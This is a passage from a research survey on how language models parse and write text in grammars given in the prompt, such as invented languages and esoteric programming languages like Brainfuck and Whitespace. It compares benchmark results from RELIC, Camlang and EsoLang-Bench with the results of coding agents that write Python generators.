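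The evidence for this shift in method is good but incomplete. GPT-5 classified the reasoning, and it agreed with human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 answers. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the only evidence for those two models is that their token use followed the same pattern. It is also unclear whether the models could have done better by persisting. Nobody told them to use CYK, and a longer derivation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, just as a longer output does.

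Petty and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, on prompts from 100 grammars with the correct answers, but accuracy did not change significantly. The answers were only "yes" or "no", with no derivation, so the models were trained to answer at once, which is the hardest way to do the task. Training that rewards correct answers after a chain of thought might work better. *Reasoning Core* (2025) offers exercises for this purpose, in which a model has to decide whether a string fits a generated grammar or write out the string's parse tree.

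### Practical grammars need less searching

RELIC's grammars are harder than their size suggests. Their rules are random, so a symbol such as `t64` may come from many different nonterminals, and nothing in the string marks where one part ends and the next begins. A model therefore has to search through combinations of rules.

People who design formats and programming languages usually avoid this problem. In the calendar grammar, `(start_?` immediately shows which rule applies, and a closing bracket marks the end. In JSON, an opening brace always starts an object. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (2025) notes that parsing takes time proportional to the length of the string for deterministic languages, in which the parser never has to guess between rules. For unambiguous grammars, the time grows with the square of the length. Doubling the length of a JSON document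 therefore roughly doubles the work of checking it, instead of multiplying it by eight.

This makes RELIC a poor guide to how models handle a typical company's query language. On the other hand, its invalid strings were easier to detect than real mistakes because Petty and colleagues picked the symbols at random, while a faulty program is usually correct except for one or two tokens. Real languages can also have far more rules, though a single command uses only a few of them.

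### Writing instead of judging

Another reason to doubt that RELIC scores apply to writing is that a model checking a string has to find out which rules could have produced it, while a model writing one can choose the rules itself. A user's request does limit that choice, as the instructions did in RoboGrid's translation task.

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, tested this kind of writing. Their prompts contain a grammar that defines two invented languages side by side, and the model has to translate a sentence from one to the other. Each rule has two right-hand sides. This small example uses English and Japanese:

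```
S  → < NP VP , NP VP >
VP → < VB NP , NP VB >
NP → < I , watashi wa >
NP → < the box , hako wo >
VB → < open , akemasu >
```

The second rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, so "I open the box" becomes "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The table shows the percentage of translations that matched the correct sentence exactly.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
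|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| 117 | 97.9 | 94.6 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| 6,037 | 68.8 | 2.9 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 |

Accuracy also falls with grammar size in writing, but at much larger sizes than in RELIC. GPT-5 still translated most sentences correctly with thousands of rules. Differences in the models and in the kinds of rule probably explain some of this. The larger grammars seem to have grown mainly by adding pairs of words, with little change to the sentence structure. This fits GPT-5's most common errors, which were using the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. Changing the word order made little difference.

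These figures understate how often the output was valid, because a sentence with the wrong noun can still be grammatical. The exact scores also depend on the set-up. In a separate experiment with the same word orders and alphabet, GPT-5 scored only 21.2% with 8,026 rules.

In a rough check against results by sentence length, the compounding formula underestimates GPT-5's accuracy on long sentences. Accuracy was 95.0% for sentences of around 5 words, 75.3% at 20 words and 73.4% at 36 words. If the error rate per word had stayed the same after 20 words, accuracy at 36 words would have been about 59%. The actual figure is higher, probably because the averages combine easy and hard grammars, which have different error rates. GPT-5 was nearly always right with a small grammar, even on long sentences, and this kept the average up.

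### Newer models and outside tools

RELIC scores for models newer than o3 are hard to find, and related tests have mixed results. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 115 tasks about formal languages and the machines that recognise them. GPT-5 solved 20.0% of the tasks and o3 solved 27.8%, a difference of nine tasks that could be due to chance.

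The low scores partly reflect strict marking. In one task, the model simulates a machine that checks whether `abba` is a palindrome, then reports the number of steps, the final state and two counts of marks on the tape. The answer is marked correct only if every part is right. On average, o3 got 56.3% of the parts right, about twice its score for complete answers. o3's scores don't clearly support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy falls steadily as the type of language gets more complex. It solved 33.3% of tasks in the simplest class, 20.7% in the next and 28.6% in the third, and each class had fewer than 30 tasks.

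Newer models seem to make fewer syntax errors when the notation is simple. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 made no parsing errors in formal proofs, while weaker models such as GPT-4o failed mainly because of syntax. Accuracy still fell for every model as the proofs got longer. It was close to zero for many weaker models at around 40 lines, but fell much more slowly for the stronger ones.

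A model that can run code doesn't have to do the parsing itself. It could write a short CYK program, copy in the grammar and let the computer make the ten million comparisons. Direct tests of this on grammars in a prompt are hard to find, but Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, tested the same idea on 40 kinds of algorithmic problem. Some of these involved strings or filling in tables, as CYK does. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved the problems in three ways:

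| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reason in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| Write a Python program and work out its result by reasoning | 17.4% |
| Write the same program and run it | 48.8% |

Writing the program made almost no difference unless a computer ran it. The models often had a correct method but made mistakes carrying out the steps. The advantage of running the code remained large as the problems got harder. A model could also check its output with a parser, as coding agents do with a compiler, but it would still have to copy the grammar into the parser correctly.

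## Do models learn more from rules or from examples?

A model that has to parse a random grammar has only the rules, but someone who documents a real language can usually add examples. The rules determine which forms are legal, including forms that no example shows, and the examples show which legal form fits a particular request.

Take a small language for controlling lights, with three examples:

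| Request | Command |
|---|---|
| Turn on the kitchen light | `on kitchen` |
| Turn on the kitchen light for five minutes | `on kitchen for 5` |
| Turn off the kitchen light | `off kitchen` |

The examples don't show whether `off` can also have a duration. Both of these grammars produce all three commands:

```
Grammar 1
<command> ::= "on" <room> <time>? | "off" <room>
<time>    ::= "for" <number>

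Grammar 2
<command> ::= "on" <room> <time>? | "off" <room> <time>?
<time>    ::= "for" <number>
```

The command `off kitchen for 5` is valid under Grammar 2 but not under Grammar 1. More examples would prove that this form is legal only if one of them contained it. If a thousand examples don't, the form is probably illegal, but it could be rare. A single line of grammar would show whether it is legal. But neither grammar shows whether `for 5` means five minutes or hours, which the second example makes clear.

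Rossi and Prestwich's results with PyOPL roughly fit this division. The grammar document helped more programs compile than three solved examples did, but the examples led to slightly more correct answers.

### Learning from sample strings alone

Researchers can test what examples teach by themselves by leaving the rules out of the prompt. In an early study of this task, *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how well models generate strings from a language after seeing only examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that such measures can mislead. When they added more valid strings to the prompt, new valid strings became more probable, but so did nearly valid strings that broke a rule.

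They therefore tested whether models could tell the two apart. Their languages come from grammars like this one, of which these are four of the ten main symbols:

```
<A15> ::= <A11> <A12> <A10> | <A12> <A10> <A11>
<A12> ::= "987" | "87"
<A11> ::= "65"  | "645"
<A10> ::= "31"  | "123"
```

The string `658731` is a legal `A15`. Changing the last digit to 2 makes it illegal, because a 3 can never come directly before a 2 in this language. The full grammar has 21 rules, but they produce about 34 billion strings of 30 to 72 digits, so any set of examples is a tiny sample.

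Ghosh and colleagues prompted the model with up to 1,024 strings, divided by separators such as semicolons, and no instructions. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to new valid strings and to strings that a single edit had made invalid. The score is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability per token than a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

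The 18 base models tested had 0.5 to 13 billion weights. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models. When the models were fine-tuned (trained further, which changes their weights) on strings from the same language, every model eventually scored above 0.99, typically after about 512 strings.

Part of that difference comes from the number of strings. But fine-tuning still did better in most models when both methods used the same number, although prompting came close in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The strings therefore contain enough information to learn this language almost perfectly, but most of these models learned only some of it from a prompt.

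Larger or newer models weren't always better at this. Mistral 7B beat the 12-billion-parameter version, and Llama 2 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of symbols mattered too. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that models had barely seen in pre-training, learning from the prompt was worst, while fine-tuning results changed much less.

These results probably understate what examples can do, because the models had no post-training and couldn't reason before judging a string. A current reasoning model could compare the strings, write down a possible rule and check it. No prompt in the study contained the grammar, so the results can't show whether 21 rules would have worked better than a thousand strings.

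### Translating from a grammar book

Natural languages allow a more direct comparison of rules and examples because a grammar book contains both. In a well-known test by Tanzer and colleagues, models translated between English and Kalamang, a little-documented language they had not learned in training, using a 500-page grammar book. They did much better with the book than without it, which suggested that models could learn a language from written rules.

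*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) then split the book into its translated examples and its explanations. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences. The chrF++ score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with the reference translation in short sequences of letters and words.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
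|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book, but they account for nearly all of its benefit when translating into English. When translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. That gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues tidied the examples and added a word-by-word analysis of each. A few hundred tokens of well-chosen examples did even better.

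Aycock and colleagues attribute the scores to vocabulary. Across their prompts, translations improved as more of the words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt, and the explanations did not significantly improve them further. Any help from the explanations probably came mainly from the Kalamang words they mention. However, this is a correlation across a small number of prompts, and a translation with the right words but the wrong endings can still score well on chrF++.

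Rules helped slightly more when the task was about grammar. In one test, Gemini had to tell an original Kalamang sentence from a version with its words out of order. The best prompt combined the book's examples with a standardised list of grammatical features, such as word order, and beat the examples alone by up to three percentage points. *LingGym* (2025) also found that grammatical explanations, translations and similar clues helped every model it tested work out a missing word and its analysis.

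### When explanations beat examples

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, found a clearer benefit from rules. They made new languages by disguising French and Latin with ciphers that replace each letter with one or two others. The ciphers hide the words but keep the grammatical patterns. For example, the plural of French `corail` (coral) is `coraux`, and a model that knows this rule can apply it to the disguised word.

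Every prompt included the necessary dictionary entries. Some added the relevant part of a grammar book, and others added only the translated examples from that part. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini wrote exactly the right phrase in the new language after reasoning step by step.

| Phrase to write | Dictionary only | With examples | With examples and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 0% | 15% | 66% |
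| Masculine plural noun with adjective | 0% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Verb | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Verb with plural noun | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Average of all 14 types | 0% | 1.8% | 9.5% |

The last column adds explanations to the same examples, so the improvement comes from the explanations. The improvement almost disappears when a phrase needs several rules at once. Fine-tuning the model on worked solutions raised the average to 62.9%, but it didn't help with the Latin-based grammar, which was left out of the training.

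Differences in experimental design probably explain much of the disagreement with the Kalamang results. Most of the words Marmonier and colleagues tested appear nowhere in the grammar excerpts, so the model had to apply a rule to a word that no example covered. It also got one relevant excerpt instead of 500 pages, and a single wrong ending made the answer wrong. A formal language is closer to this test, because a parser rejects a command that is even slightly wrong.

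### Camlang

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models on Camlang, an invented language with a full grammar book and dictionary. All of its features occur in human languages, but no known language has the same combination. The models answered 47 multiple-choice questions written in Camlang, such as how a cat could get to another continent.

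| | Correct in Camlang | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.8% | 95.7% |
| o3 | 46.8% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 89.4% |
| Linguistics student | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The student used the same grammar and dictionary that the models had in their prompts, and took about 11 minutes per question. There was only one student, whose training in linguistics would have helped, but the result shows that the materials are clear enough to use.

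The models got some answers right while making little use of the grammar. Liu and colleagues checked the written explanations for GPT-5's 22 correct answers and found a correct and complete analysis of the question's structure in 10, compared with 34 of the student's 41. This could underestimate GPT-5, because a model may leave out steps it took. GPT-4o was more clearly lucky on one question. When it could search the dictionary as a file, it failed to find most of the words in the question, called its choice speculative, and still picked the right answer.

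o3 scored 46.8% with the dictionary in its prompt, but 27.7% when it had to search the dictionary instead. Words in Camlang change form so much that a direct search often fails. For instance, the dictionary lists "want" as `jer`, but the text has `ńer`. To look up a word, the model must first use the grammar to work out its basic form. Most formal languages hardly have this problem, because their keywords always look the same.

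Camlang is therefore a harder test of reading than a typical command language. It doesn't test writing, since the model only chooses an option. Although the grammar book contains sample sentences, no prompt gives examples without the rules, so we don't know whether examples alone would have worked better.

### Adding examples to a stated grammar

Many developers would put both the rules and some examples in the prompt. In RoboGrid, adding solved examples to the grammar made no detectable difference. The instructions already described every loop and condition in order, so the model had little to learn from the examples about which form to choose. It also still had to keep track of the brackets itself.

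Examples helped much more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which tested four obscure programming languages (Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815). The prompts contained documentation and a few examples. The researchers then had the models solve problems, checked the solutions by hand and added the correct ones to later prompts. When the prompts included solutions from DeepSeek, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on a set of Pyth problems and from 51% to 65% on a set of Minipy problems.

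*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) argues that examples helped in Pyth because it resembles Python, so a model can reuse what it already knows. In the paper's own five languages, which work quite differently from Python, examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Pyth translates into Python, but most of its commands are single characters, so a Pyth program looks very little like a Python one. The gains are also reported only for Pyth and Minipy, too few languages to show that examples help less as languages differ more from Python.

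The added solutions came from problems similar to those in the test, so a model could have borrowed their methods as well as their syntax. To separate these effects, researchers could add the same solutions in Python and see how much of the gain remains.

How much an addition to the prompt helps also depends on what the model already knows. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models dictionary entries while they translated invented human languages into English. The entries raised Qwen3.5-9B's chrF++ score by an average of 9.8 points for languages with made-up vocabularies, such as Klingon, and 5.1 points for languages that borrow their words, such as Interlingua. A small gain can therefore mean either that the model already knew the added material or that it couldn't use it.

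Corrected mistakes may be more useful than further correct examples, because they show what is forbidden. Obuchi (2025), in *A Method for Adapting Code Completion LLMs to New Languages*, had a model fill gaps in sample programs while a parser reported its errors. The model then summarised the cause of each error and how to fix it, and the summary went into later prompts. According to one summary, the language's resemblance to C may lead a model to omit a semicolon or use a type that doesn't exist.

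Prompts with only the documentation did comparatively poorly in Obuchi's tests. Prompts with the summary gave about the same accuracy as sending the model a new error message after every failure, and they used far fewer tokens. Someone documenting a new language may help models more by adding a short list of likely mistakes than by adding another page of valid programs.

Clean comparisons of rules and examples in formal languages are hard to find. Rossi and Prestwich's test comes close, but their document isn't purely formal and PyOPL isn't wholly new. A better test would use an invented language. It would ask for some commands that need a form missing from the examples, and others where several forms are legal but only one is right.

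## How do models fare in programming languages with little public code?

*EsoLang-Bench*, which Sharma and Chopra released in March 2026 and revised in May, uses five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. Their complete rules are public and they can express any computation, but few people have published programs in them, so they are rare in training data. A model also has few public examples to learn from when it works in a company's own language, though such a language is usually much easier to use.

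| Language | What a program looks like |
|---|---|
| Brainfuck | a string of one-character commands that change numbers on a tape |
| Befunge-98 | a grid of characters that runs in four directions |
| Whitespace | nothing but spaces, tabs and newlines |
| Unlambda | functions applied to other functions, with no variables |
| Shakespeare | a play in which the characters store numbers and the dialogue changes them |

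The benchmark has 80 problems, such as adding two integers, sorting a list or counting primes. Each prompt contains one problem and about 80 to 140 lines of documentation for the language. A program counts as correct only if it produces exactly the right output in six tests, so the scores measure more than valid syntax.

### A short program in Brainfuck

Brainfuck's whole grammar fits in two rules:

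```
<program> ::= <command>*
<command> ::= ">" | "<" | "+" | "-" | "." | "," | "[" <program> "]"
```

The interpreter ignores all other characters. A program works on a row of cells, each of which starts at zero and can hold a number up to 255. The arrows move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. A comma reads one character of input and stores its numerical code, while a full stop prints the character whose code is in the cell. Commands in brackets repeat until the current cell is zero.

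*EsoLang-Bench* prints one model's first attempt at a program that adds two integers:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

This is what happens when the input is `5 7`:

| Commands | Effect | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | read the character `5`, which has code 53 | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | move right and read the space, which has code 32 | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]` | take 1 from the second cell and add 1 to the first until the second is empty | 85 | 0 |
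| `<.` | move left and print the character with code 85 | 85 | 0 |

The program is valid, but it prints `U` instead of `12` because it never reads the 7 and adds character codes instead of numbers. The paper shows a different output, which this program can't produce. A correct version has to skip the space, convert the codes to numbers, and turn the sum back into the characters `1` and `2`. The tests also include negative numbers and `999 1`, whose sum is too large for one cell.

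### Scores without tools

The table shows how many of the 80 problems each model solved, according to the May version of *EsoLang-Bench*.

| Model | Python | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini | – | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
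| Kimi K2.5 | 79 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or 9 problems out of 80. Each model's score in these languages is its best result across several prompting methods, some of which let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. Given only the documentation, no model solved more than five problems in any of the languages.

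Every solved problem came from the easiest quarter of the benchmark. Sharma and Chopra conclude that models fail once a problem needs several steps of reasoning. But they graded difficulty by the underlying algorithm, and the order of difficulty can be different in Brainfuck. One Medium problem asks for the characters at even positions in a string. The six-character program `,[.,,]` appears to solve it, because the loop prints one character and then reads two. Adding two integers, an Easy problem, takes far more code. Hard algorithms therefore can't be the only reason that every model failed every Medium problem.

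Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the number of problems solved from 26 to 31 out of 2,000, based on the sum of the scores in the paper's table. This gain of 0.25 percentage points is even smaller than the 0.8 points given in the paper's text.

It is also unclear which examples the prompts contained. The May version lists only problems from the benchmark itself. A model could have solved three problems in each language just by copying, yet in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and language, the score with examples was three or lower. Either the models often failed to copy a program from the prompt, or the prompts contained different examples. The March version supports the second explanation, since it describes examples that don't reveal any solutions.

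It is also unclear which models produced the scores. The March version attributes them to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, but the May version gives nearly the same numbers for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4's scores match GPT-5.2's exactly in all eight results for Brainfuck and Befunge-98 that both versions report, which is unlikely for two different models. The scores were very low whichever models produced them, but they aren't a precise measure of how well GPT-5.4 does without tools.

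### Two patterns of failure

*EsoLang-Bench* finds that whether failed programs fail during parsing or afterwards depends much more on the language than on the model. Only 12–20% of Brainfuck programs failed to parse, while 55–65% ran but gave the wrong output. In Unlambda, 88–95% failed to parse, and in Whitespace all of them did.

Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the amount of public code. They think models have seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to learn the syntax but not enough to program well, and too little Whitespace and Unlambda to learn even the syntax.

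The benchmark's own figures don't support this division. In May 2026, Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub repositories tagged with each language. There were 125 for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98, so Whitespace has more despite being on the "too little" side. Tags are optional, so these counts are rough, but a second measure doesn't separate the two languages either. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) estimated how many files a large collection of public code contains in four of the languages. The table shows their estimates and the most common failure in each language. The failures come from the *EsoLang-Bench* website, except the one for Whitespace.

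| Language | Files per 10 million Python files | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | about 100 | wrong output (83.9%) |
| Befunge-98 | about 10 | error while running (93.4%) |
| Whitespace | about 10 | does not parse (100%) |
| Shakespeare | about 1 | error while running (59.2%) |

Befunge-98 and Whitespace are about equally rare on this measure, but programs written in them fail in opposite ways. Shakespeare is the rarest of the four languages, yet most failures in it happened after the interpreter had accepted the program.

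The strictness of each grammar may explain the pattern better. A Brainfuck program is valid as long as its brackets match, so even an ordinary English sentence is a valid program. Almost any grid of characters will also run in Befunge-98, where mistakes tend to cause endless loops. In Unlambda, by contrast, every backtick needs exactly two expressions after it, and one missing symbol makes the program invalid. Shakespeare's grammar is also fairly strict, but it consists of stock English sentences that a model can copy from the documentation.

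A low rate of parsing errors in Brainfuck is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the language. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they can't see the training data, and that proving the effect of scarcity would require inventing a language and controlling how much of it a model sees in training.

### The same problems with an interpreter

The follow-up study, published in June 2026, tested coding agents, which are models inside a program that lets them edit files and run commands. Sharma and colleagues used the same 80 problems in every language except Unlambda, whose interpreter was too slow. Each agent received a short reference guide to the language and worked through the problems in order in one long session. It could run its own tests any number of times and submit up to three programs per problem.

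| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

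GPT-5.4 missed only one of 320 problems. Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two. When they moved GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to a different agent program, each lost at most two problems per language.

Tests in familiar languages barely show these differences. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real Python projects, the same six agents score within 6.6 percentage points of each other, while here 88 points separate the best from the worst. However, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini differed in reasoning setting as well as size, since GPT-5.4 ran at its highest setting and GPT-5.4 mini at a medium one.

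### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The best agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three programs by hand, none of them longer than 115 characters. Its 1,884-character handwritten program for adding two integers failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests, and reused the Python code for later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this method metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

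A much simplified generator could look like this:

```python
code, position = [], 0

def move_to(cell):
    global position
    step = cell - position
    code.append(">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step)
    position = cell

def add(source, target):
    move_to(source); code.append("[-")
    move_to(target); code.append("+")
    move_to(source); code.append("]")
```

Calling `add(7, 2)` at the start of a program, when the current cell is cell 0, produces this:

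```
>>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]
```

The model only has to decide which cells to add. Python keeps track of the current cell, writes the right number of arrows and always closes the bracket. The agents' real generators also had functions for copying numbers, comparing them and doing arithmetic digit by digit, which gets around the limit of 255.

The method also limits the build-up of small errors in long outputs, because a short Python function leaves fewer places for mistakes and the model is good at Python. Correcting the function also corrects all the Brainfuck it generates.

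Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by making the two best agents write code in the languages directly. The number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. Part of the drop may be due to less convenient testing, because the ban on generators also took away the agents' shell, the tool for running commands.

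The generator did not have to be in Python. With a JavaScript generator, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 63. With Rust, which has stricter rules, they solved 79 and 55, respectively.

### Advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues tested whether weaker agents would do better with two kinds of help in using this method. The first was written advice based on Opus's successful sessions. It recommended building a generator, explained how to handle numbers and listed cases to test. The second added working Python code to the advice, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

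| Language and agent | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck, Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98, Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference, but the code helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini a lot. These two agents could evidently use a generator but had trouble building reliable parts for one. Haiku couldn't use the parts either.

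The large gain in Befunge-98 is harder to explain. For Brainfuck, the code included functions for arithmetic and printing. For Befunge-98, the code was only a small simulator of the language, and the agents could already run Befunge programs. Perhaps the simulator's source code was useful as a description of the language, because it shows exactly what each command does. If so, a company with an unusual language might help a model more by giving it the parser's source code than by writing longer documentation. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

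More test runs didn't make up for a weak method. When Sharma and colleagues limited test runs to between 3 and 30 per problem, a higher limit helped Opus in both languages and Sonnet in Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near zero even with unlimited runs. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet used, so longer outputs don't explain its lead over Sonnet.

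### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used the same problems and judged programs by the same standard, but they let the models work in different ways. In *EsoLang-Bench*, the model answered each problem separately and had to write the whole program in its reply. In the follow-up, an agent could test its work, use other software to generate the program, and keep useful code for the next problem.

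The first study gave the model more help in one respect: when it allowed revisions, it showed the model the input and expected output of every test that counted towards the score. The follow-up kept these hidden, so agents had to write their own tests.

Brainfuck results for OpenAI's models show how much the set-up matters:

| Set-up | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
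| Documentation and three examples | 2 |
| Up to five revisions after seeing test results | 5 |
| Agent in the first study (GPT-5.2 Codex) | 11 |
| Agent in the follow-up, writing Brainfuck directly (GPT-5.4) | 29 |
| Agent in the follow-up, free to use a generator (GPT-5.4) | 79 |

The first three scores could belong to either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so newer models may account for some of the improvement in later rows. Access to an interpreter doesn't guarantee a good result, since the agent in the fourth row could run its code and still failed 69 problems. The agents in the follow-up were newer and had instructions to test every program thoroughly and use all three submissions before giving up. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

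Without tools, a model that had to produce a Brainfuck program in its reply nearly always got it wrong. A product that passed the model's reply straight to an interpreter would nearly always fail too. But the result didn't measure what models can do when they are able to test their work.

*EsoLang-Bench* argues that its documentation was sufficient because one of its authors used it to solve most of the problems. But the author could also run each attempt in the interpreter, while a model with only the documentation had to get the program right the first time. The agents in the follow-up worked under conditions much closer to the author's.

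Sharma and Chopra also concluded more broadly in their *EsoLang-Bench* conference abstract that in-context learning mainly activates what a model learned in training. The follow-up partly supports this, since the best agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But GPT-5.4 could also do a fair amount without Python, solving 29 problems by writing Brainfuck directly.

### From 0% to 100% in Whitespace

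The largest reversal was in Whitespace. No model solved a single problem from a prompt, but three of the six agents solved all 80. The commands themselves are fairly ordinary. This program prints the letter A, with S for a space, T for a tab and L for a newline:

```
push 65            SSSTSSSSSTL
print character    TLSS
end                LLL
```

The first two symbols mean "push", the third is a plus sign, and `TSSSSST` is 65 in binary. The next L ends the number.

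Part of the difficulty is producing invisible text. The March version of *EsoLang-Bench* suggested that models might lose spaces and tabs when they convert text to tokens and back. Sharma and Chopra later found that the conversion preserves a correct program exactly. But models kept adding visible text, even when told to use only spaces, tabs and newlines. GPT-5.4 answered one problem with a code fence, an English introduction and a mixture of visible and invisible characters.

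The paper is inconsistent about whether the interpreter ignores visible characters or rejects them. A program with an English introduction or a code fence would probably fail either way, because Whitespace treats the introduction's spaces and the fence's newlines as commands.

The test software could also have contributed to the zeros. Such software often trims spaces and newlines from the ends of a model's reply, and Whitespace programs like the one above need the three newlines at their end. *EsoLang-Bench* doesn't report trimming, so this is only a possible cause, but it is worth checking because every model scored exactly zero.

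An agent can avoid typing the invisible characters. Before starting on the first problem, Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line Python program that converted named commands such as `push` and `add` into spaces, tabs and newlines, so it could then write programs in readable words. It isn't clear whether the agents needed such a generator. According to the Sharma and colleagues website, GPT-5.4 and Opus solved Whitespace problems without one, and banning generators barely affected their scores. But according to an appendix to the paper, Whitespace programs have to come from a generator. The agents may have preferred to use one but managed without it when they had to.

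Whitespace was the easiest of the four languages for agents with tools, none of which did better in another language. It has built-in commands for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers, which a Brainfuck program must build from single steps. The score of zero is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to program in Whitespace.

### Newer models

Results for models newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are hard to find. *EsoLang-Bench* scheduled a new round for November 2026, with at least 40 unpublished problems. Testing the best agents on the original problems again could reveal little, since GPT-5.4 already solved nearly all of them in the four languages it tried. It would be more useful to know how many of them a current model can solve from the documentation alone, without running any code.

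## Why are formats that were rare in pre-training more fragile?

Brainfuck is rare in training data, but it is also hard to use, so low scores in it don't show that rarity is the cause. The main reason to expect rarity itself to matter is that each token a model writes depends on both the rule in the prompt and the model's tendency to pick whatever usually came next in similar training text. These favour the same token in a common format, but in a rare one the tendency may favour a token from a more common format, and the model then follows the rule only if the prompt has the stronger influence.

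### A toy example

One of RoboGrid's languages starts a conditional with `when` instead of `if`. Suppose a model has reached a point where a conditional must begin, and that from habit alone it would give `if` 50 times the probability of `when`. The log-odds of `when` against `if` are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Because of how softmax works, this equals the difference between the two tokens' scores:

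```
ln(P(when) / P(if)) = score(when) − score(if)

habit alone:        ln(1/50) = −3.9
habit and prompt:   −3.9 + s
```

Here s is the amount by which the rule in the prompt shifts the scores towards `when`. If s is 3.9, the two tokens are equally likely. For the model to write `when` 99% of the time, the log-odds must reach ln(99) = 4.6, so s must be 8.5. A stronger habit needs a stronger prompt:

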